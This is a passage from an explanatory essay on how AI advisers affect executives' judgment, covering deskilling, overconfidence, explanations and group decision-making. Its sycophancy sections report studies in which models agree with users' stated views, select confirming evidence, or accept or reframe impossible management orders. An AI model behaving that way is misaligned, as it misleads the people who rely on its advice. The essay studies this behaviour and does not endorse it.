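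The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with procedures done without AI in the three months after. The share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for that fall.

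Lost skill may not have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

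A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were about the same.

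The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors go back to working alone. But their trial was too small to rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

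People who start out with AI may also never acquire the skill. This matters for a new chief executive who has never valued a company without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 maths problems with or without AI and then took a short test without it. Those who had used AI solved fewer of the test problems and gave up more often. More people dropped out of the group without AI, which may have exaggerated the gap.

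*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar results over longer periods. In one study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, homework scores rose after students adopted AI, but their closed-book exam scores fell. In a high-school mathematics trial, unrestricted AI improved students' practice work but lowered their later scores without it. A version designed to guide students largely avoided that harm. How people use AI may therefore matter more than whether they use it. In a small study of six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies.

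None of these studies tested leaders. Doctors and students repeat similar tasks many times and can often learn whether they were right, while a chief executive may judge three acquisitions in a decade. She has less routine skill to lose, and any loss would be harder to notice.

### Practice without AI

If skill does fade, the obvious remedy is to do some of the work without AI. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, calculates how much would be needed. In this model, skill fades at a rate γ, and people rebuild it only by working on cases in which the AI fails. If the AI fails in a share π of cases and φ measures how much people learn from each failure, the share of the work they must engage in to keep their skill is:

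γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Using illustrative figures, Bauer calculates that people must stay engaged in 75% of the work in software development, where the AI is assumed to fail 30% of the time, and in 92% of the work in radiology, where it is assumed to fail 10% of the time. If an AI failed 1% of the time, with the same learning and fading rates as in software, people would have to stay engaged in about 99% of the work, which very few companies would pay for.

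The conclusion follows from the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails, which seems too strong. A finance director who values a company himself and later sees how it performs can learn from the result even if the AI's valuation was right. If he learns from every case he works through, he may not need more practice as the AI improves.

Practice also means accepting worse results, because the AI often does the work better. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a company that must make this sacrifice today to preserve skill it may need later. Employees can take that skill to another employer, so the company bears the whole loss but may receive only part of the benefit. But ambitious employees have a reason to leave a job that teaches them nothing.

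Direct evidence that practice works is scarce. Wharton's discussion mentions periodically taking AI away to keep people's skills sharp, but only as an untested suggestion. The closest experiments are about learning with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that made people think about how they were using an AI assistant led them to rely on it less often for answers. When they later worked without the assistant, they did about as well as people who had never had AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, though they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder to begin with.

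A company can keep the cost down by practising on decisions other people have already made. Four times a year, the finance director's team could value a company that somebody else bought five years ago, using only the information available then, and compare their figure with what happened next. A mistake would lose no money, and the team would get an answer in a week instead of years. They would need cases they don't remember, because knowing that a company later went bankrupt makes it easy to value correctly.

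A leader with a capable AI adviser mostly needs to know how to check a valuation, which is a different skill from valuing a company. Someone who can build a good cash-flow model may still overlook a wrong assumption in a polished one. Practice sessions should therefore include some AI valuations with planted errors and some with no errors, so that the team also learns when to leave a sound recommendation alone.

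## How AI advice changes a leader's opinion, and whether judging first helps

The chief executive reads the AI's paper herself even when she has a well-practised finance director to check the valuation, and her opinion of the motor maker changes as she reads. She may move towards the AI's figure, and she may become surer of her own judgment, whether or not the figure is right.

### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

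For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chip maker, and asked each for a private forecast of the price a month later. Some participants, chosen at random, then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to anyone. Everyone then gave a second forecast.

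The two groups began with similar expectations. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that the ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, and the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers took decimals as a sign of overconfidence, but they are a crude measure, since someone can copy an exact figure from a chatbot without being sure of it.

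The researchers offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extended the past rise into the future, and its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives. In the groups, people who were uneasy about such a steep rise could say so, and nobody wanted to look naive by naming an extreme price. The experiment did not test these explanations separately.

The experiment's main weakness is that everyone forecast the same price on the same date, so 300 executives provided only one test of whether optimism was justified. The price presumably ended below what most of them expected. If Nvidia had surged that month, the ChatGPT users might have been more accurate. Their version of ChatGPT also had no live market data, which current systems can look up. No group reconsidered alone, or used ChatGPT and then talked with each other, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from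 using AI and how much from not talking with other people. It is better evidence that the source of advice can push similar people in opposite directions than that AI makes executives worse forecasters.

People can also react differently to identical advice. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes a study in which 140 senior American executives faced the same decision about investing in a technology and received the same AI recommendation. The researchers distinguished four decision-making styles: rational, intuitive, dependent (seeking support from others) and avoidant (putting decisions off). Depending on their style, some executives invested up to 18% more than others, according to *Same AI Advice Prompts Executives to Make Entirely Different Choices* (2021). An even split would put only 35 people in each style, so the 18% figure is uncertain.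 The study also predates ChatGPT. Still, it gives a board reason to ask what each director took from the AI's paper rather than assume they all read it the same way.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A leader who realises she can't judge a valuation can ask for more time or a second opinion. She has less reason to if the AI's answer makes her feel she knows enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model was almost always wrong and relying on it couldn't be a sensible use of a good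 adviser.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people with access to it declined only 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the answers right and those with access got 9.2%, so some people with access must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

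Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped a little. They consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they still seldom declined to answer. In one of these experiments, people without AI got 27% right and declined 41%, while people with AI got 16% right and declined 8%. At those rates, someone without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI would lose about 36 cents. The effect was about as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

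The questions were trivial and the stakes tiny, and Marcoccia and colleagues note that the effect may differ when the AI is usually right. If it were right 98% of the time, correct answers would replace most of the missing "I don't know" answers, which would be an improvement. The danger is that leaders may be just as ready to answer in areas where the AI is weak.

AI advice doesn't always make people more confident. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 83 out of 100 after AI advice, 83 after human advice and 79 after no advice. These differences could easily be due to chance. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither kind of advice changed what they did when money was at stake.

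### When the AI returns the leader's own view

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often give higher ratings to answers that match their own views. A leader may share a hunch with the AI, get back a polished argument for it, and mistake that argument for independent support.

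The way a leader phrases a question makes a large difference to how sycophantic the answer is. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rewrote each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions as a plain statement, a belief and a conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. Their sycophancy scores were about 24 percentage points higher for the rewritten versions, and rose with the certainty the user expressed. "I am convinced" also drew more sycophancy than "the user is convinced". The topics were hobbies, relationships and health, and AI models scored the answers, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to business. Still, a leader who wants a valuation should probably ask what the company is worth rather than say "I'm convinced this company is worth €200 million".

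Many newer models resist the most obvious kind of leading question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 choices between two reasonable options, such as calling a cat Luna or Willow. Older models tended to agree more with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?", while recent ones tended to agree less. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 percentage points across all of them. The models could answer only yes or no, so the test shows which way they lean but can't show what they would write in a full board paper.

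An AI adviser may agree with the chief executive's view even if she never states it. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested AI systems on financial tasks. Their performance fell only slightly or moderately when a user disputed a correct answer, but substantially when they had information about the user's preferences that pointed to a wrong one. The chief executive may word her question neutrally, but an adviser with access to her emails still has evidence that she has wanted to buy a motor maker for years.

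Some models also accept instructions that make no sense. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models business cases with flawed orders from management. One order was to move half of a product's customers from bottles to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100% of their current level. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused to go ahead on that basis. GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to redefine the goals so that it could comply, and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted the order. In another case, the target for a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide was 100 users in its first month, and only Claude questioned it. The study used only one case for each kind of flaw, and newer models have replaced these, so the ranking of vendors means little. A company could easily run a similar test by giving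 its own AI adviser a few impossible instructions and seeing which ones it challenges.

### How much sycophancy changes decisions

Agreement from an AI can harden people's opinions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one of its experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its answers 9% higher. One possible reason, from an exploratory analysis, is that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

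An AI can also mislead someone with true information if it selects only what fits their theory. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover the rule behind a sequence of numbers, which was that they were all even. Someone who thinks the rule is "add two each time" learns nothing new from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both rules. Participants who saw randomly chosen even numbers discovered the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who talked to an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot did no better than one told to confirm people's guesses. Similarly, a chief executive who believes that electric motors are a growing market could receive ten accurate reports of growth and never learn that all the growth is in a type of motor the company doesn't make.

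The broadest experiment on sycophancy had more reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices across 30 tasks, from dividing an investment portfolio to forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided either after chatting with an AI or without one. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing them further apart. Where a task had a correct answer, the AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

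Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that the AI would push choices apart. The most likely explanation for the result is that even slanted advice contains useful facts, and that experienced users allow for the slant. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI much more sycophantic than users were used to, choices moved together less, though they still didn't move apart. People who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than people who used it less. The 28% of executives who used no AI in a typical week at the start of 2026 may therefore be worse at allowing for its flattery, because they have had less practice.

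Both results can be right, because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI with no AI. An ordinary, somewhat sycophantic adviser may be better than none and worse than a franker one. People may also find it harder to discount praise when they ask about their own conduct in a quarrel than when they ask about a portfolio. If so, the chief executive should be more wary of the AI's answer when she asks whether she handled last year's failed acquisition well than when she asks what the motor maker is worth.

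### What explanations add

Leaders often ask an adviser to explain its recommendation so that they can judge it for themselves. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for innovations with social benefits. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation, and others saw the recommendation with a written explanation. According to a summary by the D^3 Institute at Harvard, the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the AI was GPT-4.

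*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations without explanations improved evaluators' decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people who had no AI. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, even when an independent expert panel would have kept it. The researchers think the explanations reduced useful overrides by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". They judged decisions against the panel's opinion, not against whether the innovations later succeeded, so some of the "wrong" rejections may have been sound.

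*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change people's accuracy, however persuasive the text was.

Complying with the AI more often can improve a leader's decisions. If explanations halved both the good and the bad overrides of the chief executive who lowered accuracy from 90% to 85%, accuracy would rise to 87.5%, because she would spoil fewer good recommendations. An explanation can therefore reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance at once, and the balance depends on how good her overrides were before. She wants an explanation that makes her less likely to reject sound advice without making her less likely to reject unsound advice. A persuasive paragraph can't do this if the AI can write an equally persuasive one for unsound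 advice.

A link to a customer's contract is more likely than the AI's explanation to help a leader tell whether a claim about revenue is true, because the leader can check the claim against the contract. The explanation also may not describe how the AI reached its recommendation, so finding no flaw in it is weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

### Writing down a judgment first

A leader can record her own view before she reads the advice, but she may still replace it with a worse one. The executives in the Nvidia experiment all made a private forecast first, and those who then consulted ChatGPT still ended up less accurate.

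A record is still useful for seeing how the advice changed a leader's opinion. If the chief executive writes "€100 million, 60% sure" and after reading the paper writes "€160 million, 90% sure", she can ask what made her so much surer. The reason may be a fact she has confirmed, or only that the paper was well written. After 20 or 30 such decisions, she could start to see whether her revisions usually bring her closer to the truth.

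Judging first also has a drawback, because people tend to stick to what they have already decided. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research on human advice in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer, when going halfway would have made them more accurate. If the motor maker is worth €200 million, a chief executive who starts at €100 million and moves a third of the way towards that figure will end at €133 million and turn down a good purchase at €150 million. Committing to a figure can therefore make a leader rely too little on the AI instead of too much. Judging first helps most when the leader knows something the AI doesn't, and least when her first figure is little more than a guess, in which case she would do better to record that she doesn't know.

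She should also keep the record from the AI. Parikh's models agreed with a user more often once the user had settled on an option, so an adviser that has seen "€100 million" may produce a valuation closer to that figure. If she wants her reasoning criticised, she can submit it as an anonymous memo and ask whether its valuation is too low, too high or about right. This only partly protects her if the system can recognise her from her files.

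### Asking the AI to comment on a plan

In some designs, the leader explains their reasoning and the AI comments on it instead of giving a recommendation. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. They asked 21 people to manage a portfolio of investment funds on a simulated trading platform. In one round, the AI recommended funds. In another, participants wrote down what they planned to do and why, and the AI added comments to their text. Everyone tried both versions, in random order.

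| | AI comments on the person's plan | AI recommends funds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| Felt confident in their decision | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Said the AI gave them new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Would use it in real life | 76% | 86% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

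When the AI commented on people's plans instead of giving recommendations, they examined more funds and were less confident, but were more often satisfied afterwards. They took twice as long, with about half of that time spent writing the plan. Their portfolios were slightly better spread across countries but slightly less well spread across industries. Reicherts and colleagues had 21 participants and did not test whether these differences could be due to chance, so the figures are only a rough guide.

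The interviews show how both versions could fail. One participant said he had followed the recommendations "without thinking too much about it". Another found the comments on his plan too tied to his own way of doing things. Some people looked for sentences that confirmed their strategy, and one admitted this could make him overconfident. Others ignored good advice about spreading their risk because it didn't fit their reading of the news. Writing a plan first therefore didn't eliminate over-reliance and could increase under-reliance.

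### Delays, required reasons and questions

A company could also make its leaders wait before they approve an AI recommendation, but extra time alone may not achieve much. Conlon and Schwardmann found no relationship between how long people chatted with the AI and how far their choices moved together. They didn't assign people to longer or shorter chats, so this is only indirect evidence about a compulsory delay. How a leader uses the time is likely to matter more. The Nvidia executives who used theirs to talk to each other improved their forecasts, and the chief executive could spend an afternoon calling the motor maker's customers. She has a rival bidder and a four-day deadline, so a day spent only rereading the paper would use up a quarter of her time.

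If a company asked a leader for reasons only when she overrode the AI, approving its recommendation would be less work than rejecting it, and she would approve more often whatever the merits. Asking for a reason in both cases removes that bias. The reason also has to be her own, since an AI can write a convincing justification for either decision in seconds. A sentence that names a fact she has checked is harder to fake than a long argument.

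Personal consequences for accuracy may help people judge advice better than paperwork does. Small payments for accuracy made Marcoccia's participants consult a bad adviser less and answer more accurately. The researchers connect this with older findings that people rely less on faulty automation when they are accountable for accuracy. A leader with a lot at stake should already be careful, but much of that stake may depend on whether others approve of her decision rather than whether it is right.

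A leader can also have the AI ask her questions. "What would have to be true for this purchase to fail?" may remind a chief executive of the customer contract, but only if she already knows about it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the number of questions the AI asked was unrelated to how much choices moved together. Choices moved together more when the AI stated more objective facts and gave a larger share of arguments against the user's leaning. These are correlations too, but they suggest that a leader gains more from new evidence than from prompts to reflect on what she already knows.

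This favours an AI that supplies evidence without a verdict. Reicherts and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pilots had to choose where to divert a flight. An AI that continuously showed relevant information about nearby airports led to less over-reliance than one that recommended an airport, and the pilots accepted it more readily. Combining the two made decisions faster. Leaving out the verdict can lead to a worse decision when the AI is the better judge, because a leader may weigh good evidence badly. A reasonable compromise is for the motor maker's chief executive to read the evidence for and against, write down a figure, and only then open the AI's valuation. Somebody else should choose the question that produces the evidence, so that the question doesn't reflect her preference.

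The best-supported and easiest remedy for sycophancy is to have a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and that it worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another answered it. A company could add this step to its AI adviser once, and leaders would not have to remember to phrase things neutrally.

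Leaders may not enjoy advice from an AI told to put accuracy before agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini with one given that instruction. When simulated users repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer, the ordinary version was accurate 60% of the time and the franker one 82%. But in experiments with about 400 people, who discussed policy or asked for feedback on emails, participants found the franker version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. It didn't change their opinions more often or improve their final emails, though people who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose some confidence in their views.

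Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found an AI less useful and less enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic than usual. Users may like about as much agreement as they are used to. If so, a leader could come to accept a franker adviser after a few weeks. Until then, she may be tempted to go back to the old one, so the board may want a say in which version she uses.

The time these methods take matters less for large decisions. Ten minutes spent writing down a valuation is easy to justify before a €150 million purchase, but a manager who approves 60 discounts a day would need ten hours to do the same for each one. A chief executive can't estimate a figure for each of the several hundred companies in a search, but before the AI begins she can write down what she wants from an acquisition, including which businesses she would refuse to buy at any price. If she then accepts a recommendation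 that doesn't meet those criteria, she will at least notice that she has changed her mind.

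## Groupthink and the devil's advocate in human groups

A chief executive who writes down her criteria may notice when the AI has changed her mind, but she still has to judge whether the change was wise. Her colleagues could help. In the Nvidia experiment, the executives who talked to each other improved their forecasts. But discussion helps only if people voice their doubts, and members of a senior team often keep quiet. The best-known explanation is what the psychologist Irving Janis called "groupthink". He argued in 1971 that a group's drive for agreement can override its appraisal of the alternatives.

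### How Janis explained bad group decisions

Janis developed the theory of groupthink in books published in 1972 and 1982. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) summarises it as a chain of causes that starts with a fairly cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it. Cohesion alone isn't enough, but groupthink becomes likely when the group is also isolated from outsiders, lacks methodical procedures, has members with similar backgrounds and beliefs, or has a leader who promotes a favourite option. Stress adds to the danger, for example when the group has recently failed, or when it faces a threat and sees little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

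Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their own doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. Such a group considers few alternatives, ignores the risks of its first choice, makes little use of experts and has no plan in case its choice fails.

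Janis's most famous example of groupthink is the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed in Cuba, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had hardly challenged the plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, objected in private memos but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, told him to stop pressing his doubts because the president had made up his mind. Janis considered this mindguarding.

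In October 1962, many of the same men had to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. This time Kennedy encouraged them to question everything, had them work in subgroups, brought in outside experts, and stayed away from some meetings so they would speak more freely. They settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis treated this as a model of good group decision-making.

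Janis's remedies resemble what Kennedy did. Leaders should invite objections and avoid stating a preference at the start. Members should discuss the problem with trusted associates outside the group and report back, and outside experts should come to meetings and challenge the members' views. Once the group has provisionally agreed, it should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air any remaining doubts. Janis also recommended that at least one member act as devil's advocate, arguing against the proposal whatever their own view.

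### The criticism, and what survives it

Janis built the theory of groupthink on four American fiascos and two successes, and later added the Watergate cover-up. Aldag and Fuller argue that such cases can't show what causes fiascos, because pressure to agree and belief in a decision are also common in groups that do well. They also cite evidence that people who know a decision failed tend to infer that the process was bad. They found no study that had tested the whole theory and none whose results fully supported it. The experiments had students work on invented or simulated problems.

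Of the causes Janis proposed for groupthink, cohesion has the least support from tests, although he thought it essential. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and found little or no support for cohesion's role. In one of them, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with colleagues they know well. A separate analysis of nine studies found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but suggested that cohesion may do harm in large groups held together mainly by personal liking.

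In the most rigorous historical study, Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared ten cases with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. They agreed with Janis about his seven cases, and found that faults in organisation and procedure were associated with groupthink, while cohesion and stress were not. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 didn't fit the groupthink pattern, which shows that a careful process can still end in disaster. But the comparisons relied on books and articles written by people who knew how each event had turned out.

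Another researcher, McCauley, pointed out that Kennedy's advisers made two decisions about the missiles. They quickly agreed on tough military action, which he counted as groupthink, and only then thought carefully about which action to take. McCauley also concluded that some advisers before the Bay of Pigs, and during the escalation in Vietnam, had agreed in public without being convinced. In such cases, a leader may be able to learn of existing doubts by asking advisers one at a time.

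The best-supported part of groupthink theory is about leaders. In several experiments, groups whose leaders pushed their own view proposed fewer solutions or used fewer facts. In one, groups tended to go along with a leader who stated a preference early, even though members privately agreed with it less. Aldag and Fuller object that this is nearly true by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear fewer. This objection applies less to a 1952 experiment by Maier and Solem, which measured whether groups got the right answer. When only one member knew it, 76% of groups got it right if the leader encouraged everyone to give an opinion, compared with 36% if the leader was inactive.

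Some evidence suggests that methodical procedures and accountability also help. In a 1991 experiment that Esser describes, groups whose members had to answer for the decision found it harder to agree but made better and less risky decisions. A follow-up found similar effects on how members worked together in groups of men, but not in groups of women.

A chief executive can therefore make disagreement easier by speaking last. But if the AI's paper opens with a firm recommendation, the directors will have read a strong opinion before she speaks. These experiments didn't test written recommendations, but they are another reason to keep the AI's recommendation separate from its evidence.

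### Two ways to organise disagreement

If nobody objects, a leader can assign someone to object. In 1587, the Catholic Church began assigning a "devil's advocate" to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Management researchers have turned the idea into a three-step procedure. A team writes a proposal and states its assumptions. A critic then looks for everything wrong with the proposal, without having to suggest anything better. The team answers the criticism or revises the plan, and the two sides repeat the process until both accept the result. For the motor maker, the critic might attack the claim that revenue is stable, and the team would have to check that claim against the customer contracts.

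Dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced to business planning in 1969, goes further than devil's advocacy by requiring a rival plan. One team sets out a plan and its assumptions. A second team reverses the important assumptions and builds the best plan it can on the reversed ones. If the first team assumes that the motor maker's largest customer will stay and that designs are hard to license, the second assumes that the customer will leave and that licences are available. Its counter-plan might be to license a design and build the motors in-house. The two teams then debate in front of the people who will decide. Together they settle which assumptions to believe and build the final plan on those.

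Cosier, who studied both methods, says the fundamental difference is that one requires an alternative plan, and suggests that leaders may get the benefits without it. For an acquisition, though, the alternative may be the most valuable part, because it can give the board a fallback if a critic persuades the directors that the motor maker is a bad purchase.

In a 1986 experiment, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups using either method made better recommendations and examined their assumptions better than the consensus groups, and those using dialectical inquiry examined their assumptions best. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision. That could matter a great deal when the group also has to carry out the decision.

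Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, report that groups using either method produced significantly better work than their average member. The methods may get better results because organised conflict draws out knowledge that polite discussion leaves unused.

Other experiments compared the methods with an "expert" approach, in which staff specialists analyse the problem and present a proposal that nobody is assigned to oppose. An AI adviser's paper reaches the directors in much the same way. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that past research showed both methods improved on the expert approach. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments is one of two reviews usually cited for the conclusion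 that these techniques improve group decisions.

The studies disagree about which method is better. In a study of 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer, the reverse of the 1986 result on assumptions. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), which used a business game with students and experienced managers, favoured dialectical inquiry for long-term planning. Its participants were also more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus, contrary to earlier experiments. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies and found that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The field studies are weaker evidence about cause,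 because companies that carry out a full dialectical inquiry may differ from others in many ways. The experiments are stronger evidence about cause, but they mostly used students and left out the leader, so their results may not apply to real companies.

### When the critic doesn't mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an assigned critic could replace a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of two experiments. In the first, groups of four considered how much to compensate an injured person. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, which let the researchers script what each participant read. Everyone favoured less than $150,000. In some groups, one member appeared to argue sincerely for a much larger sum. In others, the same arguments came from someone the experimenter had openly asked to play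 devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original position. The assigned criticism seemed to make them surer of that position.

A second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with her assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three advocates. Even the advocate known to agree with her position did no better than the other two, although she used the same words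 as the sincere dissenter.

Nemeth suggests that role-playing shows no courage or conviction, and that people think differently about an opponent they can't persuade. An assigned objection is also weaker evidence that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, and a director who speaks up only when she means it objects to 40% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. When she objects, the chance that the recommendation is wrong rises from 10% to 31%, before anyone has heard her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every recommendation, so only the content of his objection can move the chance from 10%.

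That makes it reasonable to discount an assigned critic, but it doesn't explain why the criticism would strengthen the original view. People may treat the exchange as practice in defending their position. By answering each objection, they may convince themselves and end up with more reasons for their position than they started with.

The researchers also scripted the arguments of the "authentic" dissenters in these experiments, and in the second experiment an accomplice typed them in. The difference therefore came from the participants' belief that the dissent was sincere. A leader could try to exploit this by secretly asking a director to object, but if the others found out, they would have a reason to discount every later objection. Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas but not whether a group reached the right decision, and more ideas don't always lead to a better choice.

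*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) also found that real disagreement was more effective than a devil's advocate at preventing groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. The experiment put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option before they met, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which suggests that groups look harder for evidence against their favourite when they feel less sure of themselves.

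*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) provides the clearest evidence that real disagreement improves decisions. Groups of three chose among four job candidates, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. In most groups, the researchers split that evidence so that members could identify the best candidate only by combining their information.

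| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

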